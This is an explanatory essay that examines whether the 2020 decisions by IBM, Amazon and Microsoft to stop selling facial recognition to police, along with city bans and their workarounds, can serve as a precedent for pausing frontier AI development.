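# The 2020 Corporate Moratoria on Facial Recognition as a Precedent for Pausing AI Development

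## How police use facial recognition, and what a precedent would have to show

Facial recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. In June 2020, during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd, three of the largest American technology companies stepped back from selling it to police. IBM announced its decision on 8 June, Amazon on 10 June and Microsoft on 11 June.

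*Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020), an explainer for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, listed the "Big Tech moratoria" beside lawsuits and local bans as signs that the spread of a technology is not inevitable. People who want AI companies to pause can argue similarly that if IBM, Amazon and Microsoft could stop selling a profitable AI product, the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) could stop building more capable ones. This assumes, among other things, that the product was profitable and that ending sales resembles ending development. Testing the argument requires knowing what police were buying and what critics had found wrong with it.

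### From a photograph to a list of names

A police search starts with a photograph, called the probe, of someone investigators cannot name. It is often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face in the picture, straightens it, and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes whose face it is. Leslie explains that developers train such networks on large sets of labelled photographs, and after each wrong answer a procedure adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the error. The early layers come to detect edges and lines, later ones noses and eyes, and the last ones the structure of a whole face.

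*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US standards institute NIST, describes the network as a generic extractor that works on people whose pictures were not in its training data. One product can therefore serve any police force with any set of faces, without being trained on each suspect.

The police have a gallery, a database of known faces such as mugshots, which the software has converted to vectors in advance. The software compares the probe's vector with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. Each vendor uses its own scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from June 2026, gives the scores of two current products for the same pair of photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. One product scored the pair at 6,803.72 and the other at 0.4118, and both scores indicate a strong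 match.

Someone has to choose a similarity threshold, the score above which the software reports two faces as a possible match. Raising it reduces false matches, in which the software takes two different people for the same person, but also causes it to miss more true ones. The software lists the faces that pass as candidates, ranked by score. An officer or analyst then compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and looks for other evidence, such as whether the person was in the city that day.

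Police often search without a threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of faces, say 50, even when the wanted person is not in the gallery. When the person is not there, the false alarm rate is 100% by design, and a human has to reject every face. Grother also describes an intermediate approach using software from Clearview AI, a US company that sells face search to police. A search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the investigator lowers it to 42 and gets two leads.

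These police searches use one-to-many matching, which compares a face with a whole database to find out who it is. One-to-one matching checks a face against a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport. The underlying comparison is often the same, but errors have different consequences. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can try again. A false match in a police search can put an uninvolved person under suspicion of a crime without their knowing that the search took place.

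### Why a small error rate makes a long list

Take an illustration with round numbers. A police force searches a gallery of 1,000,000 faces with software whose false match rate is 1 in 100,000, meaning that one comparison in 100,000 between two different people scores above the threshold. The expected number of wrong candidates is the size of the gallery times the rate:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

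At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of one million faces returns about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is on file. If the rate is ten times higher for one group, a search for someone from that group against a million faces from the same group returns about 100 innocent people, whom an investigator then has to rule out. That rate, 1 in 10,000, would be excellent for unlocking a phone.

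Real galleries are mixed, and false matches mostly happen between people of the same sex and origin, so the make-up of the gallery matters too. Grother works through a case with 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is 1 in 10 million, assuming no false matches between the groups. Searching for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, produces about 200 false matches for the first group and about 8 for the second. The first group's rate is 100 times higher, but it has only 25 times as many false matches because it is a smaller part of the gallery. A mugshot database that over-represents the group with the higher rate would widen the gap.

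The number of searches matters as much as the size of the gallery. In another of Grother's examples, a casino checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. Even with a false match rate of one in a million, it flags five innocent visitors daily. British police had the same problem when they scanned crowds. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 2,297 of 2,470 matches by the South Wales force's system were wrong, and that only 8 of 42 were right in an evaluation of London's Metropolitan Police. False matches can easily outnumber true ones because few people in a crowd are on the watchlist.

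The multiplication treats a one-to-many search as a million one-to-one comparisons, but some products keep their false match rate per search roughly constant as the gallery grows. It also counts only candidates above a threshold. Where the software always returns 50 faces, Grother and colleagues call group differences in the algorithm's false positives "immaterial", since everyone gets 50. That seems right about the length of the list, but it leaves open whether a list of closer lookalikes is more likely to mislead the person who reads it.

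### The studies behind the criticism

The best-known evidence of bias before June 2020 concerned software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not the kind police use. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin tone. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, and Zeng and colleagues give the widest gap between them and lighter-skinned men as 34.4 percentage points. That gap was for IBM's product, which misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

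*Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up audit by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, reran the test and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The three original targets had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4%, and Kairos's was 22.5%. Public naming had led the original companies to improve their products. This matters for the precedent because a company that can fix the fault its critics complain of has no need to stop selling.

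Grother and colleagues object that people cite such results against face recognition even though the studies measured gender classification. A gender classifier sorts a single picture into built-in categories, while a recognition system compares two pictures without using gender categories. The objection is valid, but it does not show that face recognition is free of these problems, and NIST's own measurements of it were in some ways worse.

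NIST tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections of mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for East Europeans. In most tests, they were two to five times higher for women than for men. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also high for African Americans and Asians.

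Police use one-to-many matching, and the NIST study was the first published test of how race, age and sex affect its accuracy. For that test, NIST used a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false positive rates were higher for African American women.

The study also contains findings that support the technology's defenders. The rate of the opposite error, failing to match two pictures of the same person, usually varied between groups by less than a factor of three, and in the mugshots it was lowest for black faces. Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data are a large part of the problem. Several developers, including the French company Idemia and Japan's NEC, submitted one-to-many algorithms in which the team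 could detect no group difference in false positives. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* uses these last results to argue that bias cannot be inherent in the technology if some suppliers have removed it, and adds that error rates in one-to-one products are generally below 1%. The first argument is good, but an error rate below 1% offers little reassurance about police searches, since the false match rate in the illustration above was far lower, at a thousandth of 1%.

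Neither side could cite tests on the pictures police actually use, because the team left out images from video surveillance and the internet. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Domain Shift and Emerging Questions in Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) mainly argued that accuracy in a laboratory may not carry over to a police department, where people may also interpret the results differently.

Campaigners already had simpler examples from other tests. In one, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software and got false matches with arrest photographs. The first known wrongful arrest based on a false match became public too late to help persuade the companies. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, but the New York Times broke the story only on 24 June, two weeks after the companies had acted.

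### Where accuracy stands in 2026

The best products now make very few errors on good photographs. In a NIST test of early 2023, Idemia's software correctly matched 99.88% of searches against mugshots of 12 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in NIST's mugshot tests and cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The vendor's press release doesn't give the error rate, but the claimed improvement fits the trend in Grother's slides. Two products from 2014 failed to match the Lennon photographs that products from 2024 and 2025 match easily. Grother also placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery of 12 million other people, and ten recent algorithms found it from later pictures of him,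 including one in full profile.

According to Grother, a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the photo on file is not too old, and the probe image is unaltered and of reasonable quality. A blurred still from a shop camera may well not be good enough, and very small images can produce high similarity scores for photos of different people. Searches with a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose photo on file was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

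Grother reports that most algorithms submitted to NIST's one-to-one tests still have different false match rates for different demographic groups. For one-to-many searches, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 1 in 500 searches of East European women would give a false match. At that setting, one algorithm falsely matched East Asian women with other East Asian women in 1 in 16 searches, and East European men with other East European men in about 1 in 1,300. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page explains that such errors occur even with pristine photographs and can arise when a group is underrepresented in the training data. Other suppliers have largely closed the gap, so the size of the disparity depends heavily on which product a police force buys.

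Human checking is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Grother rates software far above people at recognizing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained, hurried or looking at members of a group they seldom see. The slides show two wrongful arrests, of Williams and of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, next to a diagram that defines the "system" as the algorithm and the human reviewer together. A better algorithm does not make the reviewer more reliable.

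### Five questions for each case

The technology the companies withdrew from in 2020 was therefore useful, flawed in ways that engineers could partly fix, and available from many suppliers. Whether their withdrawal is a precedent for pausing AI development depends on the answers to five questions, which the following sections apply to each case.

1. What exactly stopped: sale, use, research or training? In a sales moratorium a company stops selling to some customers, for a time or until a condition is met. In a market exit it stops offering the product to anyone. A use ban is a law that binds the agencies that would use the technology. None of these is a training pause, a halt to building more capable models, and a company can stop selling to police while its engineers go on improving the software.

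2. What did it cost the company? Giving up a minor product line proves little about firms whose whole business is the thing they would have to give up.

3. What made it act? Protest, staff pressure, bad publicity, fear of regulation and real doubts about the product can all lead to the same announcement, but they do not recur equally often, and some of them fade within months.

4. Did rivals fill the gap? Economists call it substitution when customers move to another supplier. By early 2023 NIST had tested more than 300 face search algorithms from over 100 developers, so a police force that lost one vendor had plenty of others to call. Far fewer companies can train a frontier model, which could make a halt there more effective, or could make each of them more afraid of being the only one to stop.

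5. What would end it, and did it last? Stanford HAI's brief supported a moratorium on government use until a proper testing framework existed. A halt on those terms has an exit built in, and as the algorithms improve the pressure to take it grows. An objection to surveillance as such has no such exit, since a system that never made a mistake would track people all the better.

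## San Francisco's ban and the cities that followed

On 14 May 2019, a year before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from selling facial recognition, San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8 to 1 to stop the police and other city departments from using it. San Francisco was the first US city to do so, according to KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

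San Francisco paid a driver named Denise Green $495,000 after police wrongly stopped her because of a licence plate reader error. MIT Technology Review counts such episodes among the causes of the city's facial recognition ban.

### What the ordinance forbade

The ban is one clause in a longer set of rules on surveillance. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), a companion ordinance that followed the first within weeks, makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information obtained from it. If the ban did not cover information, a detective could ask another police force to run the search. A department that receives a match it did not ask for stays within the law if it records receiving it in its annual report.

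The Board cited threats to civil rights and the risk of constant surveillance. It found that facial recognition's danger to civil liberties substantially outweighs its "purported benefits", and that the technology will worsen racial injustice. The Board didn't mention error rates in its findings, so a supplier could not have met its objection by releasing a more accurate product.

The ordinance set up an approval procedure for other surveillance tools, including licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, surveillance cameras, body cameras and software that forecasts crime. A department that wants one must send an impact report to the city's technology committee, which drafts a policy and considers it at a public hearing. The Board then votes on the policy as an ordinance. The procedure covers purchases, gifts, loans and free trials, as well as arrangements in which an outside group regularly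 supplies a department with surveillance data. Departments also had to submit policies for the tools they already owned, and the city's Controller audits compliance every year.

San Francisco's face recognition ban does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. The District Attorney and the Sheriff can also be exempt when they are investigating or prosecuting, if they certify in writing that a specific tool is necessary and explain why compliance would obstruct their work, or declare that even giving the explanation would obstruct it. The certificate is a public record. The ban does not restrict shops, landlords or private citizens.

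Anyone affected by a violation can seek a court order against the city after giving notice and allowing 30 days for a correction.

### What the city gave up

San Francisco gave up very little with its 2019 ban. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the city's police were not using facial recognition, which was nearly right. According to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019), the police had begun a 90-day test of a mugshot search system that January, as politicians were proposing the ban. They switched off access when the test ended but dismantled the servers only once the ban took effect in July. The system came from a supplier called DataWorks Plus, and the department had not disclosed it, according to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019).

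A California law that took effect in January 2020 stopped a facial recognition programme that was already running in San Diego. The law barred police from using facial recognition on body cameras and other mobile devices for three years. San Diego's regional government had introduced its mobile system in 2012 without a public hearing. According to Techdirt's *California's Ban Of Facial Recognition Tech* (2020), the software took less than two seconds to compare an image of a person's face with 1.8 million mugshots held by the county sheriff.

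The new law ended the programme after more than 65,000 scans. One spokesperson knew of no arrest or prosecution that had come from it, according to a press report quoted by beSpacific. Either the tool was nearly useless or nobody had tracked its results, so the police could point to little that they had lost. The law lapsed at the start of 2023, and the legislature did not renew it.

San Francisco's ordinance unexpectedly made city-issued iPhones with Face ID, Apple's face unlock, illegal even with the feature switched off. This happened because the ordinance defined face recognition as any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person by their face. That definition covers one-to-one matching as well as police searches.

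In December 2019, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to amend the city's ban (*Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology*, 2019). A department may now have a device with built-in face recognition if it bought the device for other reasons, cannot delete the function and does not use it. City workers still have to enter passcodes, according to 9to5Mac.

The same amendment made a less noticed change. The original clause banned any face recognition technology and any information obtained from it. The amended clause bans the technology "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" and information obtained from such technology. Read literally, this might not cover a match from another agency's computer. The police department has not relied on that reading and has treated requests to outside agencies as violations.

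### The spread to other cities and states

| City | Adopted | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 2019 | City agencies |
| Oakland, California | July 2019 | City agencies; added to an existing surveillance ordinance |
| Berkeley, California | October 2019 | City agencies; added to an existing surveillance ordinance |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | January 2020 | City agencies; added to an existing surveillance ordinance |
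| Boston, Massachusetts | June 2020 | City agencies, including requests to outside parties |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City agencies, and private businesses in places open to the public |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | February 2021 | City agencies, with a procedure for exceptions |

Most of these cities copied San Francisco's basic design, which restricts only the city's own staff. Boston's council voted on 24 June 2020, the day the Robert Williams story appeared. Its ordinance forbids officials to ask a third party for a search, but lets police use evidence that came from face recognition if nobody in city government requested the search. Minneapolis, where Floyd died, restricted its own departments, but the county sheriff, who also works in the city, remained free to use the technology.

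Portland went furthest, with the only ordinance in the table that covered businesses with no connection to government. One ordinance barred city bureaus from using facial recognition, effective immediately. A second, effective from January 2021, barred private businesses from using it in places of public accommodation such as shops, restaurants and hotels. People may still use it to unlock their own phones. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater.

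The protests of summer 2020 sped up the spread of city bans. In the Washington Post, MacMillan (2024) quotes Chris Harris, an Austin civil rights campaigner, on the scale of the outcry. Austin's council included its ban in the same June 2020 resolution that restricted tear gas and chokeholds. Jackson, Mississippi; Portland, Maine; and Pittsburgh followed that year.

Biometric Update counts roughly 18 city bans on facial recognition by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023, by which time some places had repealed theirs. As of May 2024, the Security Industry Association counted 21 cities or counties and one state, Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use.

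Vermont's law of October 2020 forbids police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorises it. The legislature made an exception the following year for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children.

Maine's law, in force since October 2021, bars most government bodies from using facial recognition themselves. Police investigating a serious crime may still ask the FBI or the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles to run a search, but a match alone does not justify an arrest.

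Virginia loosened its restrictions within a year. From July 2021, its local police could not buy or deploy facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. A second law, in force from July 2022, allowed it for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person, but barred live tracking. Under that law, the software must have a true positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups.

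The 98% figure measures how often the software finds a person who is in the gallery, not how often it proposes an innocent person, which is the error that leads to wrongful arrests. The clause on demographic variation only partly addresses this error, since a product could produce false matches equally often for every demographic group.

### The police case, and the evidence for it

Police argue that a face search gives them a name when they have no other leads. This argument proved persuasive in New Orleans. The city banned the technology in December 2020, a month after *The Lens*, a local news outlet, revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). Homicides then rose, the mayor and police leaders pressed for access, and the council reversed its decision in July 2022.

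Police chief Anne Kirkpatrick later cited the escape of ten inmates from the city jail in May 2025 as "the exact reason" why the technology is critical, saying it had identified one of them that day. The Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local anti-crime group, says the cameras found two of the inmates within minutes of the alert.

Opponents of bans have also argued that rules would work better. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019) that good oversight could ensure that police used the technology appropriately.

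*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2024) offers the best support for the police view. The study compared 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that adopting facial recognition was associated with lower rates of felony violence and homicide, without wider racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. Following cities over time controls for fixed differences between them, but the study cannot fully rule out that departments that bought facial recognition were also buying other tools or changing their tactics.

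An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), found that the technology was associated with a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates. The two papers cover different sets of cities and offences, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't settle the question of racial disparity either.

Evidence from individual departments is more limited and less favourable to the technology. Between October 2022 and July 2023, New Orleans police made 13 authorised searches. Biometric Update reports that five returned a possible identity, reviewers judged two of those to be bad matches, and none led to an arrest. A supporter could blame the procedure, which investigators complained was too slow.

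The harm from police use of facial recognition is hard to count. MacMillan found lawsuits from seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, over arrests in which facial recognition had played a role. By May 2025 the known total was at least eight. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of police searches, but they are only a minimum. Police seldom mention face searches in their reports. Because they treat the results as leads, prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about the searches, so someone who accepts a plea deal may never learn that software identified them.

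In the known cases, the software's mistake was only the first step toward the arrest. Detroit police put Williams's old driving licence photo into a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only watched the shop's video. The contractor was in effect judging whether Williams resembled the man in the video, and the software had already selected him for that resemblance. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. This remedy is less restrictive than a ban and deals with the accuracy problem fairly well, but it does nothing about the surveillance that worried San Francisco's Board.

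### How the bans held

Police in San Francisco and Austin got around their bans by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. MacMillan found that San Francisco police had requested at least five such searches since 2019. In 2020 and 2021 two officers asked a state and local intelligence centre to identify robbery, assault and stabbing suspects, and one of them also asked police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said that the requests broke the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them, but the city imposed no consequences.

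Austin police received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that had a contract with Clearview AI. Austin officers explicitly requested searches by email in at least six cases between May 2022 and January 2024. To prevent such workarounds, Austin's resolution had forbidden the use of "information obtained" from facial recognition. One Austin detective wrote that the robbery unit had recommended the Leander officer who ran most of the searches, so knowledge of the workaround had spread within the department.

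These numbers are small for cities of that size. Five improper searches in about four years would mean that San Francisco's ban mostly worked, but the figure comes from the police department's own disclosure. Chesa Boudin, the city's former District Attorney, told MacMillan that police also sent "be on the lookout" flyers around the Bay Area, and that other forces might then run the photographs through facial recognition and send back a name. The police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The regional intelligence centre confirms that it passes on any lead it finds, and its director said that his analysts would not withhold a lead to a murder suspect. The exception for unrequested information makes that lawful if the recipient logs it.

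A non-profit group later sued the city, alleging repeated violations. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted breaches.

After lifting its ban, the New Orleans council passed rules it called guardrails. The original draft required a judge's approval before each search, but the council dropped the requirement after the judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, as The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports. The final ordinance limited police to certain crimes and to still images, which they had to send to trained examiners at a state centre. The police also had to report each request to the council.

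While the police were making those few official searches, some officers were also getting matches from a private non-profit, Project NOLA. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that the group had been running live face recognition on more than 200 cameras since early 2023. Its founder, the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, compiled the gallery himself, partly from mugshots, and the group has said it contains more than 30,000 people. When a camera found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

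Project NOLA claims that the cameras played a part in at least 34 arrests. Nobody can check that figure because neither the city nor the group publishes a full list of the arrests. At least four of the people arrested faced only non-violent charges, and none of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

The city's District Attorney, Jason Williams, defended the arrangement by comparing Lagarde to a resident who looks out of her window and reports a crime. The ordinance covers what police do, so his comparison would be fair if police had only received tips, but they often went to Lagarde first.

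In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde stills of the thief. Lagarde used clothing recognition to find better footage, then face recognition to get a possible name. The detective checked social media and obtained a warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later a camera spotted him in the French Quarter and alerted the police. The man pleaded guilty to theft. The police report mentioned neither the face match nor the live alert.

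Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised concerns and the Post began requesting records. Project NOLA's staff kept telling police where wanted people were by phone, text and email. Two council members proposed an ordinance to widen police use, and one of them withdrew it that August for further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). By then Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own camera network. Project NOLA was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies.

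### What a use ban can reach

A use ban binds the customer, so it covers every supplier. If one company refuses to sell to San Francisco's police, they can go to another, but the ordinance bars them from using any company's product, even a free one. That matters because police may be able to get the software without paying money. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) describes how Milwaukee police considered giving a software company 2.5 million jail photographs in return for search licences worth $24,000. A ban also lasts until legislators vote publicly to end it, whereas a company can drop a promise on its own.

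A city ban is weak because it covers only the city's own employees, whereas a company's refusal to sell to police applies in every town. In 2020 Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh council member, warned his colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and had no control over it. He correctly predicted how police elsewhere would get around their bans. But he was too harsh in calling the bill "window dressing", since a ban at least stops officers from running easy, routine searches at their own desks.

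Bans that cover only face recognition also allow other ways of tracking people. Veritone, a software company, sells a tool called Track that follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Because it uses no biometric data, most laws against police face recognition don't cover it.

San Francisco's ban was still in the city's Administrative Code in November 2025, but voters had weakened the approval procedure that accompanied it. Proposition E, passed in March 2024, left the ban on face recognition in place but lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a policy, and then keep using it unless the Board rejects the policy. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who helped fund the measure, also donated to the police department's real-time crime centre. 48 Hills, a local news site, argues that City Hall should have treated such close ties as a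 warning sign, and that its failure to do so shows how far the city has strayed since the ban.

Elsewhere, narrower limits have outlasted the push for complete bans. In 2025, the Security Industry Association counted four states (Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia) and at least 19 cities in nine other states that expressly barred their police from live face recognition.

Federal use of facial recognition is now the larger gap in city bans. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to give local police the face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. A city can forbid its own officers to use the technology, but it has no authority over the federal agents.

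In 2026, cities have turned to rejecting licence plate readers. By August, dozens had cancelled contracts with the supplier Flock Safety, although privacy experts told Diaz (2026), in *Flock Safety alternatives*, that some replacements are no better. San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to stop using Flock, five months after a majority had backed the contract, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026).

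## IBM: leaving the market for general-purpose facial recognition

The scope of a company's refusal to sell depends on how the company words it. IBM announced its refusal in a letter dated 8 June 2020 from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, to five Democrats in Congress who had just introduced a police reform bill: Senators Cory Booker and Kamala Harris, and Representatives Karen Bass, Hakeem Jeffries and Jerrold Nadler. The blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter in full. Most of the letter concerns police misconduct cases, a federal misconduct registry and money for job training, and only one paragraph covers facial recognition.

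### What Krishna wrote

The paragraph opens by announcing that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." The word "analysis" covers gender classifiers like the IBM product that had performed badly in *Gender Shades*.

Krishna didn't define "general purpose". Software companies normally use the phrase for a product that any customer can buy and put to any use. On that reading, IBM remained free to build a face search system for one client and one purpose. The sentence also covers only "IBM" software, which leaves room for the company to install another firm's face-matching software.

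Few people in June 2020 read IBM's announcement as limited to general-purpose facial recognition. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, encouraged the broader reading by announcing "a sunset of facial recognition products", without the general-purpose qualifier, in a tweet reproduced in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. The trade press was more careful, and Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* described the company as "mostly exiting" the business.

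Krishna then wrote that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms, or purposes inconsistent with IBM's own values and principles. This statement concerns uses and does not promise to refuse any class of customer. It also left IBM to decide what counts as mass surveillance and what fits its values. The statement is stricter than the announcement in one respect. Because it covers other vendors' technology, IBM could not avoid it by using someone else's algorithm.

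In the letter, Krishna asked for a "national dialogue on whether and how" US police should use facial recognition. He did not ask Congress for a moratorium or single out the police as customers, though people later said he had. He called AI a powerful tool that can help police keep citizens safe, and wanted vendors and users to test it for bias and have the tests audited. He set no date or condition for IBM's return to the market, and did not mention existing customers or research.

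### What IBM told reporters

The claim that IBM had ended its research came from what the company told the press. Peters, a reporter at the technology news site The Verge, wrote that IBM had told the site it would no longer develop or research the technology. Other outlets merged this statement with the letter. Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* attributed the statement about ending development to Krishna.

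IBM gave Axios a narrower account. According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, the company would "no longer market, sell or update these products" but would support existing clients as needed. The two statements are compatible, since a company that stops updating a product has stopped developing it. But one reported sentence about research doesn't settle whether IBM ended all its work on face recognition or only the work behind the discontinued products. An end to research would be the closest thing in IBM's case to a training pause, but it is the least publicly documented part of IBM's exit.

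### The call for export controls

Three months later, IBM asked the US government to restrict other companies too. In July, the Commerce Department had invited comments on whether exporters should need new licences for facial recognition and similar surveillance technology. *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* (Shepardson, 2020) reported on 11 September that IBM wanted new limits on exports to repressive governments.

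IBM aimed its proposal at one-to-many matching, which it called the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling or other human rights violations. It distinguished this from one-to-one matching. Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM calls for regulation to control exports of facial recognition technology* lists the measures the company proposed:

- Control exports of the high-resolution cameras that collect the images and of the algorithms that compare them with a database.
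- Limit certain foreign governments' access to the large-scale computer components that an integrated system needs.
- Restrict access to online image databases that developers could use to train one-to-many systems, where the people pictured may not have clearly consented.
- Update the department's country groups to reflect each country's recent human rights record.

Digital Watch's *IBM advocates for US to limit facial recognition exports* notes that IBM also wanted the controls to be multilateral, for example through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses.

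This was more ambitious than the June letter. Controls on cameras, computers and training images would have made it harder for a government to build its own system after an American supplier refused to sell it one. They would not have affected sales to police in the United States or in friendly democracies, and IBM did not claim that every one-to-many search is an abuse. But IBM had now named the type of system it considered most dangerous, and it soon had work in Britain that critics could compare with that description.

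### Two contracts with the Home Office

In August 2020, two months after the letter, the press reported a £7 million contract between IBM and the Home Office, the British ministry for policing and immigration. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* describes the work as an interface and platform for the National Law Enforcement Data Service, a planned single point of access to police, driver and immigration databases. Police would be able to search for matches using the existing Police National Database's algorithm. IBM was already working on the project because the Home Office had extended an earlier contract without a competitive tender.

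The campaign group Privacy International called the service a threat to civil liberties because it would give police fast access to records on about 12.6 million people. The contract did not breach IBM's June 2020 announcement, since IBM was supplying access to a face search that used someone else's algorithm. Whether it involved the uses IBM had condemned depends on how police would use the searches, which the Home Office had not explained.

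The larger contract, for the Home Office Biometrics Matcher Platform, leaves less room for doubt about its purpose. The original tender, the Home Office's *Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services*, estimated its value at £49.8 million and listed facial matching for law enforcement as the last of five stages. IBM therefore knew what it was bidding for. It was one of two bidders, and the contract took effect on 28 June 2023, according to the award notice from the Home Office (2023). The stages were:

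1. Take over the existing platform from the previous supplier, including searches that compare finger marks from crime scenes with fingerprints on file.
2. Move the other police fingerprint searches onto the platform.
3. Move the immigration fingerprint and face collection onto it and install a face-matching algorithm. The Home Office called this stage an "enabler" for police facial matching.
4. Add the passport collection and two other border and immigration collections, reusing the same face algorithm.
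5. Provide facial matching for law enforcement.

The Home Office first published the value as £65.7 million, then corrected it four days later to £54.7 million because the first figure wrongly included VAT. The corrected sum covers eight years, including three optional one-year extensions, and averages about £6.8 million a year. The first term runs until June 2028, according to a further Home Office notice.

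### IBM's defence against the letter's words

The contract became a public controversy in August 2023, when Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reported it for Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, in partnership with The Verge. IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti denied that the contract conflicted with the company's 2020 commitments, saying that IBM still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform was not used for mass surveillance. The platform helped police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. It could not accept video, which a system that picks faces out of a crowd would typically need.

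The point about general-purpose software holds up on a literal reading, because the Home Office ordered a particular system for its own use, not an off-the-shelf product for any buyer. But IBM never said in 2020 that it was using "general purpose" in this sense. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* notes that an IBM policy paper also uses the phrase without defining it, and that a definition offered in 2023 could look like an attempt to change the terms after the fact.

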